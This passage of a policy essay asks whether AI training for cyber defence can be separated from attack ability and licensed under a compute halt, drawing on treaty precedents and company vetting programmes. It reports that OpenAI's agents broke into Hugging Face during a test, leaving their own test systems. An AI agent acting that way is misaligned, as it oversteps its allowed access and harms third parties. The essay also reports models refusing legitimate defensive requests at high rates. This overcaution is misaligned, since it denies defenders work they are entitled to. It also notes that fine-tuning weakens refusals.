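One way to separate the uses would be to reward a model only for patches. The grader could compare each patch with one that a human wrote. *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) refines this by rewarding a patch for having the same meaning as the human one, even if the code looks different. The grader never runs any code, including exploits. However, the method can train only on flaws that someone has already fixed, and it may reject a good repair that takes another approach.

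Running the patched program is a better check, and *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of training methods, recommends it where possible. But one triggering input tests very little. GPT-5.6 Sol's 97.3% is in doubt because a patch can stop the one crash in the test without fixing its cause, and because the model may have remembered the published fix. *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026) reports that some of its triggering inputs still crashed programs that developers had already patched, because the patch was incomplete or there was another flaw nearby.

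The remedy is to attack the patch. *P2Patch* (2026) describes a system that looks for a new exploit of the same flaw that works against the current patch, and uses any it finds to guide the next repair. *CWE-bench* (2026), a set of 250 auditing and repair tasks, applies a similar standard, under which a patch passes only if it blocks the exploits and the program keeps working.

Training a model to repair vulnerabilities well requires exploits, but that model doesn't have to write them. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) proposes keeping attack agents in a closed, audited environment, where they would help train defence-only agents that developers could release. During a halt, an existing model such as Mythos Preview could serve as the attack agent, so a developer would need a licence only to train the defender.

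A model trained only to patch flaws would still learn a skill that attackers want. Fixing a flaw properly requires working out where it is and why it happens, which an attacker also has to do. A developer who claimed that patch-only training was safe would need to measure how well the model writes exploits before and after the run, and check how quickly a little extra training could turn it into an attacker.

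### Training only detection

A model could instead learn to point out flaws without triggering or exploiting them. *VulnLLM-R* (2025) describes a model that specialises in this. Training it on general problems in mathematics, science and coding didn't help it detect vulnerabilities. Detection can evidently be quite a narrow skill, at least in a specialised model.

A detector that can't test the possible flaws it finds will raise more false alarms, a serious drawback when maintainers already have more reports than they can handle. Epoch AI attributes Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms partly to its skill at writing exploits, since a working exploit proves that the flaw is real.

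Attackers could also pass a detector's findings to another model. In the experiment by Saebo and colleagues, some models were given the source code and a written description of the flaw, but no input that triggered it. Under these conditions, DeepSeek exploited 15 of the 27 most dangerous cases and MiMo exploited 21. Both models are free to download. The flaws were already public, so the models may have known some of them, but a good description clearly helps an attacker a great deal.

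Spotting intruders who are already inside a network is another kind of detection, and it is much easier to separate from attack. In Microsoft's CTI-REALM benchmark, a model reads reports about attackers' methods and writes rules to detect those methods in a computer's activity logs. It was the only explicitly defensive test among the benchmarks that Epoch AI collected. Such rules might help attackers check whether a victim would notice them, but not break in. A developer could make a strong case for a licence to train this skill, although the resulting model would not reduce the number of flaws.

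### Leaving exploits out of the data

Developers can also remove dangerous material from the data before training starts. The best evidence that the effect lasts comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered dangerous biological knowledge out of the pre-training data of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. They then tried to restore that knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens, but the model largely resisted relearning it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites this filtering as ten times more robust than the best safeguards that developers add after pre-training.

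Training a model of that size on those 305 million tokens takes about 10^19 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. The MIRI draft would let anyone use nearly 800 times as much compute without permission, so the experiment can't show that a filtered model would stay safe if someone were determined to retrain it.

Filtering may also work less well for cyberattacks than for biological threats, because a model that understands code can often work out how the code will fail, while a model that has never read about a dangerous virus can't easily work out the missing facts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the AI company Reflection excluded collections of exploits, malware source code and descriptions of attackers' techniques from Beam's training data, and trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests. Beam still solved 9 of 14 easy hacking challenges and about half of 21 medium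 ones, but it solved few of the hard ones and failed the single expert one.

Reflection didn't publish results for an unfiltered version, so nobody can tell how much the filtering reduced these scores. Beam performed about as well as comparable open-weight models, which suggests the reduction was small.

Filtering has another disadvantage during a halt because it works only on a model built from scratch, and every existing model has already learned from unfiltered data. Beam's pre-training took roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, over three times the limit in the MIRI draft, so a filtered model of this kind would itself need an exemption.

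### Training refusals

A model that refuses to attack may still have the skills to do so. Developers train models to refuse because this takes few resources and leaves the models' other skills mostly intact. In OpenAI's own test of whether its models can be tricked into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

Refusals tend to block defenders too. Saebo and colleagues gave ten models requests to analyse flaws, trigger them and exploit them. Five of the seven closed models refused every request the researchers considered risky, but also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. None of the ten was good at distinguishing a harmless triggering input from a dangerous one. In July, leading models refused to help Hugging Face respond to the break-in by OpenAI's agents, so it turned to open-weight models instead.

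Most of these refusals, including 99.5% of those from the closed models in the test, came from filters that the companies run around their models. These filters wouldn't protect anyone from a thief who copied the model's weights. They also change little about the model itself. For example, Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5, which it offers to selected defenders, as the same model as the public Claude Fable 5 but with some safeguards lifted.

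Refusals that do come from the model are easy to lose. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that several models became more capable and refused less after training on ordinary, harmless tasks, such as using websites. In one test, a small Llama model went from refusing about 32% of harmful tasks to refusing 5%, although nobody had set out to weaken its refusals.

### Removing the ability afterwards

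Unlearning is further training that aims to make a model lose a particular ability. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a method that greatly lowered a model's score on questions about cyberattacks, with little effect on its general knowledge or its knowledge of computing. But the questions were multiple choice, and a model that answers them wrongly may still be able to write an exploit if it can read code and run experiments.

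Coding skill is hard to protect during unlearning. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) tested existing methods on problems such as removing insecure code and found that they left models practically useless for programming. The paper's own method better balanced unlearning with preserving coding skill. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* concludes more generally, citing earlier work, that an ability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it.

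Anthropic has tried a milder version on a leading model. ITPro reported that the company said it had experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" Claude Opus 4.7's cyber abilities during training. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, described the result as ahead of Opus 4.6 in general but similar to it in cyber. This is the most encouraging example of separation in a general model, especially since companies have used Opus 4.7 to patch thousands of flaws in their own software.

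It is still weak evidence. Anthropic hasn't published scores for a version trained without the reduction, so the effort may have made little difference. Opus 4.7 could also still attack. Only it and Mythos Preview exploited one of the smart contracts that Cheng and colleagues tested. The next model, Opus 4.8, did somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests when Anthropic turned its safeguards off.

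### Does general training produce cyber ability?

Carlini and colleagues attribute Mythos Preview's cyber abilities, which they did not "explicitly train", to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. They say the same improvements made the model better at both patching vulnerabilities and exploiting them. If they are right, a developer could produce a strong attack model without training it on security.

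Some experiments with smaller models suggest instead that training on software engineering does little for a model's hacking ability. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) tested two models that other researchers had trained intensively on software engineering. The seven-billion-parameter model solved none of the hacking challenges, and the 32-billion-parameter model did worse than the general model it was built from. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) also argues that training centred on code transfers poorly to security.

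These results don't refute Anthropic's account, because narrow training had damaged the models, and the smaller one could no longer follow basic instructions. Mythos Preview is far more capable, and its training covered many subjects. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check it without the training records. The word "explicitly" also leaves open the possibility that the model's ordinary coding exercises included security problems.

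### Does cyber training improve other abilities?

Spillover in the opposite direction, from cyber training to general ability, matters more for a licence because a developer could use it to build a better general model. There is little direct evidence of this. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a small security model that scored 36 and 45 percentage points higher on two general reasoning tests after reinforcement learning. Both tests require combining facts from several documents. But the training mixed cybersecurity with mathematics and instruction-following, so any of these could have caused the gains.

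*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) describes a cleaner experiment, which involved no security work. Researchers trained a model on 363 office tasks, such as editing spreadsheets, managing calendars and searching for files. None involved programming, yet the model got better at software engineering. Both kinds of work require a model to keep track of a long job, use tools and build on earlier results.

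To find vulnerabilities, a model has to form a theory, test it, recover from failed attempts and carry on for hours. Other long tasks require the same habits, so a large cyber training run would probably improve a model's general skills as an agent, though nobody knows by how much. A developer could measure this by giving two copies of a model equal amounts of training, one with cyber tasks and one without, and comparing them on unrelated work. The result would not settle how much general improvement a halt could allow.

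### How far the abilities are identical

Attackers and defenders both need to read code, suspect a flaw and trigger it. They want the same result from these steps, so no choice of reward or training data can make a model good at them for defense alone. Their needs differ only partly on exploits and patches, since defenders also use exploits to rank flaws and test repairs.

For a narrow model, "identical capability" is therefore an exaggeration. A model that writes rules for catching intruders, or one that only repairs known flaws, could be much more useful to defenders than to attackers. The phrase is more accurate for a general model, though Opus 4.6 shows that such a model can be good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. That gap closed with Mythos Preview and, if Carlini and colleagues are right, it closed without anyone training the model to attack. A developer who applied for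 a licence by citing a similar gap would have to show that the licensed training wouldn't close it too.

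## How have laws and treaties tested a claim of protective purpose?

The strongest general models are good at both attack and defence, so a licensing body could not tell from the resulting model whether a training run was defensive. It would have to judge the run's purpose. Governments have had to make similar judgements about toxic chemicals, biological agents, whaling and hacking tools. The most successful approach has been to compare the activity with what its stated purpose required. The least successful has been to accept a government's own account of its purpose.

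### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines a chemical weapon by its purpose because some toxic chemicals also have peaceful or protective uses. Armies used chlorine as a weapon in the First World War, but waterworks need it to purify drinking water, and laboratories need small amounts of nerve agent to test gas masks and antidotes. Article II treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine, research or protection against chemical weapons. The exemption applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

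The Chemical Weapons Convention limits the types and quantities of toxic chemicals a government may hold for protective purposes, so inspectors don't have to guess what officials are thinking. A government that says it is testing gas masks can justify a few grams of sarin but not several tonnes.

Member states must make declarations so that inspectors can compare them with the stated purpose. According to NACWC's *Information About the Convention*, a guide from India's national authority for the treaty, each state must declare any chemical weapons and any sites designed for developing them, such as laboratories, within 30 days of joining. OPCW inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants, and the convention caps production of the most dangerous chemicals. A state that suspects another can demand a challenge inspection at short notice, though no state did so in the convention's first 25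 years.

By July 2023 the member states of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed every chemical weapon they had declared. The purpose of those stocks was hardly in doubt, since thousands of tonnes of mustard gas have no peaceful use. Chlorine is harder to judge because it does have peaceful uses. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and could legally keep chlorine for its water supply. OPCW investigators concluded in 2023 that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. The convention's definition of a chemical weapon clearly covered the attack, but the purpose of the chlorine was not clear until it was used.

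For a cyber training run, the "types" would be the kinds of task and the behaviour the grader rewards, and the "quantities" would be the number of tasks of each kind and the total computation. A developer who claimed to be training a model to repair software would have to explain why the run included exploit-writing and why it included so much of it.

The comparison with chemicals fails once a model has been trained. A gram of nerve agent can kill far fewer people than a tonne, whereas anyone who has a trained model can copy it at almost no cost. A limit on quantity would therefore have to apply to the training rather than to the finished model.

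### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention contains almost the same test. Article I, as reproduced by the American non-profit NTI, bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Prophylactic work prevents disease, for example by developing vaccines. A separate clause bans weapons and equipment designed to use such agents "for hostile purposes". The convention took effect in March 1975 and has 187 member states, according to the UN disarmament office's page *About the Biological Weapons Convention*.

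The main difference is that nobody carries out routine inspections. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but any of the council's five permanent members can veto an investigation.

The Soviet Union, one of those five, signed the convention in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes that passed for a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth but had no right to send inspectors, and Moscow did not admit that the military was responsible until 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

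Governments can also disagree honestly about what protection requires. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed three secret American projects:

- The CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet bomblet, a small bomb for spreading germs.
- The Pentagon had assembled a germ factory in Nevada from commercially available equipment, to find out how easily terrorists could do the same.
- The Pentagon also planned to produce a strain of anthrax that might defeat the American vaccine, because Russian scientists had reported making one.

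The bomblet and factory tests used harmless substitutes for dangerous germs. The US government said that all three projects were defensive and legal, since a country can't prepare for a weapon without knowing how well it works. Critics replied that the ban on delivery devices makes no exception for protective research, and that Washington would have accused any rival it caught doing the same work in secret. Even officials in the Clinton administration had disagreed about whether the bomblets were legal. The treaty gave other governments no way to check the US claim, and in July 2001 the United States had rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections.

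A developer who trained a model to write exploits in order to test patches would be making the American argument. The argument might well be true, but under a treaty like this one, no outsider could check it by examining the training data or the grader.

The two conventions have similar wording and very different records, which suggests that inspection matters more than wording. The comparison is imperfect, however, because a chemical arsenal requires large factories and stores, while a laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a single vial. AI models are more like bacteria than chemicals because they are easy to hide and copy once they exist.

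### Permits for scientific whaling

The 1946 whaling convention gave governments even more discretion by letting them issue their own permits. Under Article VIII, a government may allow its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research" on whatever conditions it "thinks fit", and the convention's other rules do not apply to those whales. The government has to report its permits to the International Whaling Commission, which represents the member states. The commission's Scientific Committee reviews each proposal beforehand but can't block it.

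In 1982 the commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling. Japan objected, then withdrew its objection in 1986. In the first season after the moratorium took effect for Japan, its whalers returned to the Antarctic under a research programme called JARPA. A larger programme, JARPA II, followed in 2005. Japan gave the permits to the Institute of Cetacean Research, a foundation that its government subsidised and supervised. Article VIII allows the sale of meat from whales killed for research, and the proceeds helped fund the work.

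The catch figures come from *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice's judgment in a case that Australia brought against Japan in 2010.

| Programme | Species | Yearly target | Whales killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| JARPA, 1987 to 2005 | Antarctic minke | 300, later about 400 | More than 6,700 |
| JARPA II, from 2005 | Antarctic minke | 850, plus or minus 10% | About 3,600 |
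| JARPA II, from 2005 | Fin | 50, after two trial seasons | 18 in the first seven seasons |
| JARPA II, from 2005 | Humpback | 50, after two trial seasons | None |

Australia argued that JARPA II was commercial whaling in disguise. Japan said that the programme was science and that a court could not properly assess scientific policy. Japan at first wanted the judges to intervene only if its decision was arbitrary, plainly unreasonable or made in bad faith, but near the end of the hearings it accepted a stricter standard, that the decision be objectively reasonable.

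### How the court tested Japan's purpose

The judges held that a government's own opinion could not settle whether whaling was for research. They asked whether the programme involved scientific research and, if so, whether its design and implementation were reasonable for achieving its stated aims. Japan, which had issued the permits, had to explain their objective basis.

The judges held that the "research objectives alone must be sufficient to justify the programme as designed and implemented." They did not ask whether the aims were worthwhile or whether Japan had chosen the best way to pursue them, and they declined to look for the motives of individual officials. Because a government often has several reasons for a policy, an official's wish to keep the whaling fleet busy would not by itself make the research illegitimate, but it could not justify killing more whales than the research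 required.

The International Court of Justice applied this test by considering Japan's decision to use lethal methods, the scale of the killing, how Japan chose its sample sizes, the gap between planned and actual catches, the time frame, the scientific results, and cooperation with other researchers.

The judges accepted that scientists have to kill a whale to examine its stomach contents or internal organs. But Japan could not produce any study of whether JARPA II could kill fewer whales and rely more on alternatives such as tissue samples and satellite tags. One paper it did offer called lethal methods more desirable because they "could recover the cost for research".

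Japan could not explain the larger catch either. Its whalers killed 853 minke whales in the first season of JARPA II, when the maximum under JARPA had been 440. Japan said the new programme needed more whales because it would study the whole ecosystem and competition between species, but the two programmes collected much the same data in similar ways. Japan had also launched JARPA II before the commission's scientists had finished reviewing JARPA.

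The sample sizes depended heavily on choices that Japan barely explained. For example, its researchers wanted to detect a 1.5% yearly fall in the pregnancy rate of mature female minke whales, starting from 90%. They calculated that they needed 663 whales a year if the study lasted six years, but only 87 a year if it lasted twelve. They chose six years for minke whales and twelve for the other two species, although the programme was supposed to study how the three species competed. For many of the minke measurements, such choices led to a sample size of about 850 whales a year.

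Japan's researchers calculated that they needed at least 131 fin whales and 131 humpbacks a year to detect a particular change in the age of sexual maturity, but the plan called for only 50 of each. The main ship could not haul the larger fin whales aboard. When the whalers caught few fin whales and no humpbacks, Japan did not change its aims or targets. By the time of the judgment, it could cite two peer-reviewed papers from the programme, one based on seven minke whales and the other on two.

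On 31 March 2014 the judges ruled by twelve votes to four that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research. They ordered Japan to revoke them and to issue no more for JARPA II. They also found, by thirteen votes to three, that Japan had followed the commission's procedure for submitting its plan, but this did not make up for the programme's unreasonable design.

Judge Abdulqawi Yusuf argued in *Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf* that reviewing the design of a research plan was the Scientific Committee's job. He also thought the majority had contradicted itself by calling JARPA II scientific research while ruling that the permits were not for scientific research. The first objection has some force, because judges are not trained in marine biology, but the committee had no power to enforce its opinion. The second is weaker, because a programme can include real science and still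 kill far more whales than the science needs.

The majority never decided whether JARPA II was commercial whaling. This makes the test attractive for AI licences, because a licensing body could reject a badly designed training run without accusing the developer of wanting a weapon.

### What Japan did next

Japan expressed regret and promised to comply, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). Japan cancelled the next Antarctic hunt and drew up a new programme, NEWREP-A, in light of the judgment. The Fisheries Agency of Japan's *The Judgment of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)* lists the court's criticisms and answers each one. Japan had now examined some non-lethal methods, explained its sample size, set a twelve-year limit with a review after six years, and prepared a backup plan in case the whalers missed their target.

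Legal Planet's *Japan removes whaling from ICJ jurisdiction* (2015) reports that a review panel of outside experts found that Japan's whaling proposal did not demonstrate a need to kill whales. Japan did more work and emphasised the Scientific Committee's comment that Japan had made substantial progress on several of the panel's recommendations. The committee could not stop the programme in any case.

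In October 2015, shortly before the hunt resumed, Japan withdrew disputes about living resources of the sea from the court's jurisdiction. Such disputes would instead go through the procedures of the UN's law of the sea convention. The ILA Reporter's *Whaling Case Revisited* (2015) observes that the withdrawal was in effect an attempt to prevent another case like Australia's. In a joint statement on the website of the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, several governments said Japan had not sufficiently shown that it had given due regard to the judgment.

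NEWREP-A's whalers killed 333 minke whales in each of its four seasons, according to the Institute of Cetacean Research's *NEWREP-A (New Scientific Whale Research Program in the Antarctic Ocean)*. The target was about 60% lower than JARPA II's, but the catch was only about a quarter below JARPA II's average. The institute says openly that the research aimed to prepare for a return to commercial whaling. Under the court's test, that motive would not have made the permits illegal.

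In December 2018, Japan announced that it would leave the convention (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2018). It left on 30 June 2019, stopped whaling in the Antarctic and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day. Mongabay's *Japan resumes commercial whale hunting* (2019) reports that whalers had killed nearly 18,000 whales under scientific permits since 1986, most of them caught by Japan.

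Japan obeyed the judgment, and its next programme was smaller and better documented. But Japan also learned from it what a permit application had to contain, and it kept the power to approve its own applications. A training treaty that let each government license its own developers would have the same weakness.

### Export controls on hacking tools

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement between about forty states to coordinate export controls on weapons and technology with military uses. In December 2013 its members extended these controls to tools for creating, delivering and controlling "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences to take data or run an outsider's commands. They mainly wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments, but they defined the controlled tools by technical function, and defenders use tools with the same functions.

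The Bureau of Industry and Security (2015), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, proposed in May of that year to put the new controls into American law. Exporters would have had to apply for licences and describe in a letter what their products could do. Security companies and researchers objected strongly. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* explains that the control on technology for developing intrusion software would have covered demonstrations of exploits and automated tools for generating them. Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber surveillance export control reform in the United States* adds to this list self-updating antivirus programs and penetration-testing products, which companies use to test their own systems by attacking them.

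Under the Commerce Department's proposal, a researcher who found a flaw in another country's software might have needed a licence to explain it to the people who could fix it. The department withdrew the proposal, and in 2016 the US government set out to change the international text.

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement took until December 2017 to exclude vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response from the controls on technology. The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017) summarises the definitions. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to, or analysing it with, the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the repair. Cyber incident response means exchanging the information that such people need to deal with an attack. A further note excludes software updates that run only with the permission of the system's owner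 or administrator, provided the updated software is not itself an intrusion tool. Dechert's *Export Controls* (2017) describes this note as it appears in the EU's version of the list.

These exclusions depend on who receives the information and why, and leave the description of the technology unchanged. The same exploit can go freely to the maintainer of the flawed program, but not to a spyware company. This is a sensible way to protect the reporting of flaws, and a training halt should have a similar exclusion so that nobody needs permission to send a maintainer what an existing model has found. The approach is less useful for deciding which training to allow, because a training run has no recipient. The developer decides later who gets the model, and can change that decision.

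The United States finally adopted the controls in October 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) paired them with a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets companies send the controlled items to most destinations without applying for a licence. The rules took effect in March 2022. ACE is the equivalent of a standing exemption in a training treaty, and exporters decide for themselves whether a sale qualifies. Tighter limits apply to certain countries and government customers. An exporter also can't use ACE if it knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use the item to interfere with a computer system without the owner's permission.

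That last condition covers more than declared intent, because it also applies to an exporter who ignores obvious warning signs. An exporter usually has some evidence to check, such as the customer's identity and past conduct, but a developer starting a training run may have no customer to investigate.

The American rules also had a gap. Some hacking tools contain encryption, which has its own licence exception, and that exception at first lacked ACE's restriction on harmful use. *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (Soliman, De and Nadadur, 2022) explains that the bureau added a matching restriction in May 2022 to close the potential loophole. A training treaty could develop a similar gap if it had separate exemptions for, say, medical research and cyber defence. Developers would apply under whichever had the weaker conditions, so a run that taught a model to write exploits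 should face the same test under every exemption.

### Security research under state AI laws

Lawmakers writing AI bills have mostly not repeated the correction that Wassenaar's members made. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (August 2026) examined ten measures on advanced AI in seven US states. Four had become law, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. None contains a safe harbour for AI-assisted security research, which would protect researchers who act in good faith and have permission to test a system.

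The measures mostly require large AI developers to plan for and reduce catastrophic risks, which in most of the measures include major cyberattacks. They do not regulate researchers or create any offence for them. Disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection of security research, worries that the measures will still affect researchers indirectly. A developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse an ambiguous request, and under most of the measures it has no reason to check whether the user has permission. AI companies already refused many such requests before the measures existed, but the prediction is plausible because defenders already lose a good deal of legitimate work to refusals.

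Connecticut's law handles the problem best. It defines a cyberattack as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" that impairs data or a system. A company that hires someone to break into its own network has authorised the attempt, so the attempt is not a cyberattack under this definition. Disclose.io recommends this wording to other lawmakers, but notes that it does not prohibit developers from treating an authorised test as misuse.

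Checking whether an attack was authorised is a good way to tell attackers from defenders when people use a model, but it is nearly useless for judging how a developer trains one. A developer normally owns the computers that its model attacks during training, so every attack there is authorised, even if the model is learning to break into hospitals. The break-in at Hugging Face would have failed Connecticut's test because OpenAI's agents left their own test systems, but a training run that stayed inside those systems would pass regardless of what the model learned.

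### Declared intent and observable design

A statement of intent is easy to make and binds a developer only weakly. A company might sincerely train a model for defence and then change owners, come under government pressure, or have the weights stolen. The same model could then be used for attack without retraining.

Others can examine a training run's design by looking at its tasks, the graders' code, the amount of computation, and the reasons for each choice, and much of this evidence exists before training begins. Intent can still matter as supporting evidence. The whaling judges based their ruling on the design of Japan's Antarctic programme, but they also quoted a senior Japanese official who had said the programme was necessary for a stable supply of minke whale meat. They used the remark to cast doubt on Japan's explanation of its catch.

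A treaty could use both kinds of test. A licensing body could examine a model's design before a developer trained it, and rules like Wassenaar's could govern who received the model afterwards.

### The court's test on an invented application

Suppose a company wants to post-train an existing model with 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The MIRI draft prohibits any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP, so the company needs a licence. The company says it wants the model to correctly repair 70% of serious memory-safety flaws, up from 50%. In a trial run with 10^22 FLOP, which needed no permission, the model reached 58%, and the company's other trials suggest that each doubling of computation adds three percentage points. Half the planned tasks reward patches, a third reward working exploits, and the rest are general programming.

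The training run plainly involves defensive work, just as JARPA II involved science. The licensing body would then have to decide whether the run's design is reasonable for its stated aim.

| What the court examined | What the company proposes | Likely judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Use of lethal methods | Exploit tasks, which it says it needs to test patches | Unjustified unless it shows that an existing model could not supply the exploits |
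| Scale | 8 × 10^23 FLOP | Too large: four doublings of the trial run, or 1.6 × 10^23, should reach 70% |
| Choice of sample sizes | No reason given for the mix of tasks | Inadequate, especially for the general programming |
| Planned and actual catch | Nothing to compare yet | Inspectors would compare the training records with the plan |
| Time frame | A licence that it can renew indefinitely | Needs an end date and interim targets |
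| Scientific results | A promise to improve repairs | Needs a measurement on flaws the model has not seen |
| Cooperation | No software maintainers involved | A reason for doubt, though not enough for refusal |

The licensing body would reject this application. It would probably approve a revised application from the company for a run of 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP that rewarded only patches, used an existing model to attack them, and ended on a fixed date.

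However, the company could pass more easily by raising its target from 70% to 77%, because its own figures would then justify almost the entire 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The whaling judges refused to consider whether an aim was worth pursuing, so an applicant judged the same way could choose an aim to fit the run it already wanted. A licensing body would have to decide whether the extra seven points were worth five times as much computation, which is a question of policy as well as engineering.

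The licensing body would also have to judge harm separately from whether the training suited its stated purpose. Australia did not argue that JARPA II's planned catches would damage whale populations, so the judges could concentrate on whether the programme fitted its aims. But even a well-designed training run that teaches a model to repair software flaws might make it better at writing exploits. The licensing body would therefore need to set a limit on what the resulting model could do, however reasonable the training was.

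Finally, the test would have to work much faster. The judges ruled nearly four years after Australia sued and more than eight years after JARPA II began. They could still stop future hunts, but a training run might take only weeks or months, so the developer would already have the model by the time a similar ruling came.

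## Which organisations and states would count as defenders?

A licensing body applying the whaling court's test would judge a training run without considering who will own the resulting model. If a browser maker and an intelligence agency proposed the same tasks, grader and amount of computation, it would have to treat them alike. Yet the browser maker would probably use the model to repair its browser, while the agency might use it to break into foreign networks.

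Judging only the applicant would not work either, because a trustworthy applicant can design a careless training run or ask for far more computation than its purpose requires. Few organisations would look better qualified on paper than OpenAI, yet its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

Nobody yet vets applicants for licences of this kind. The closest existing practice is AI companies deciding who may use their strongest cyber models.

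### How AI companies choose defenders

Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing itself. The launch partners in April 2026 included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations. In June it added about 150 more in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. 9to5Mac (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Samsung and NATO were among the new members.

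The criterion for partners in Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) is that a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

This criterion measures how much harm an organisation's weaknesses could cause. The potential for harm is a good reason to help the organisation, but it is weak evidence of how the organisation would use an exploit. NATO, for example, has a great deal to protect, and several of its members also run offensive cyber operations.

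OpenAI lets in many more users and relies more on identity checks. It launched its programme in February. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) illustrates the difficulty of telling defenders from attackers with a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from the code's owner or from an attacker. In April the company expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that the risk depends on the user as well as the model.

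The programme is now called Daybreak. By September its users worked in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). They included cybersecurity companies, defence organisations and law enforcement. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* sets out how an organisation gets in:

1. The organisation fills in an application form. OpenAI may ask about its security expertise and the defensive work it has planned.
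2. Persona, an identity-checking company, verifies the business.
3. OpenAI reviews whether the organisation is eligible and suitable, and decides what level of access to give it.
4. The organisation's administrator turns on access for approved staff or internal projects.

Daybreak has two levels, Blue and Red. Blue covers work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking patches. Red also covers writing exploits and attacking systems with their owners' permission, and requires a separate approval and stronger verification. Using GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires a further approval on top of Red. Individuals can normally apply only for Blue. OpenAI requires them to be at least 18, have a paid account, prove their identity and sign in with a physical security key.

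Access to Astra's advanced cyber functions is narrower. In November, only Red customers could use Astra with fewer refusals. OpenAI had planned to extend this access to Blue users but had not done so by then. The company acknowledged that the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

### What vetting can establish

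These checks can show that an organisation exists, that someone identifiable is responsible for the account, and that a thief would need more than a password to use it, but not what a user will do with an exploit after copying it elsewhere. Daybreak's users must have permission to test any system they don't own, but OpenAI can't confirm every permission from an application form. OpenAI has also apologised for an error that disrupted some users' access and asked them to verify their identity again.

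The companies can make up for some of this by watching how customers use a model and cutting off anyone who abuses it. OpenAI, for example, warned in April that it might limit its more permissive models for customers who don't let it keep their data.

A mistake in granting a training licence would be much harder to correct. A Glasswing partner uses a model that runs on computers controlled by Anthropic or its cloud partners, but a developer that trains its own model has the weights and could run them in secret. A licensing body would therefore need to know more about an applicant than OpenAI knows about a customer, including who owns the applicant, how it protects its weights, who will receive the model, and which governments can give it orders.

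### Governments that defend and attack

Governments are especially hard to classify because most large ones both protect networks and break into them. The US National Security Agency spies on foreign communications and also helps secure American military systems. If its staff find a flaw in widely used software, they can tell the maker, which protects everyone who installs the patch, or keep the flaw secret and use it against foreign targets.

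The US government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. "Equities" means the competing interests of different agencies. The White House published the current charter in November 2017. Under it, an agency that finds a zero-day normally submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA, with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. The secretariat informs the other agencies within one working day, and they have five working days to agree or object. A board of representatives from ten departments and agencies, including Homeland Security, Commerce and the CIA, settles disputes, by majority vote if necessary.

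The board considers how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage they could do with it, and how valuable the flaw is to American intelligence. Each year it reconsiders every flaw it has kept secret. Confidentiality agreements with foreign or private partners exempt some flaws from review. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in the 2023 fiscal year, ten of which it had reviewed in earlier years, but did not report how many the government kept secret.

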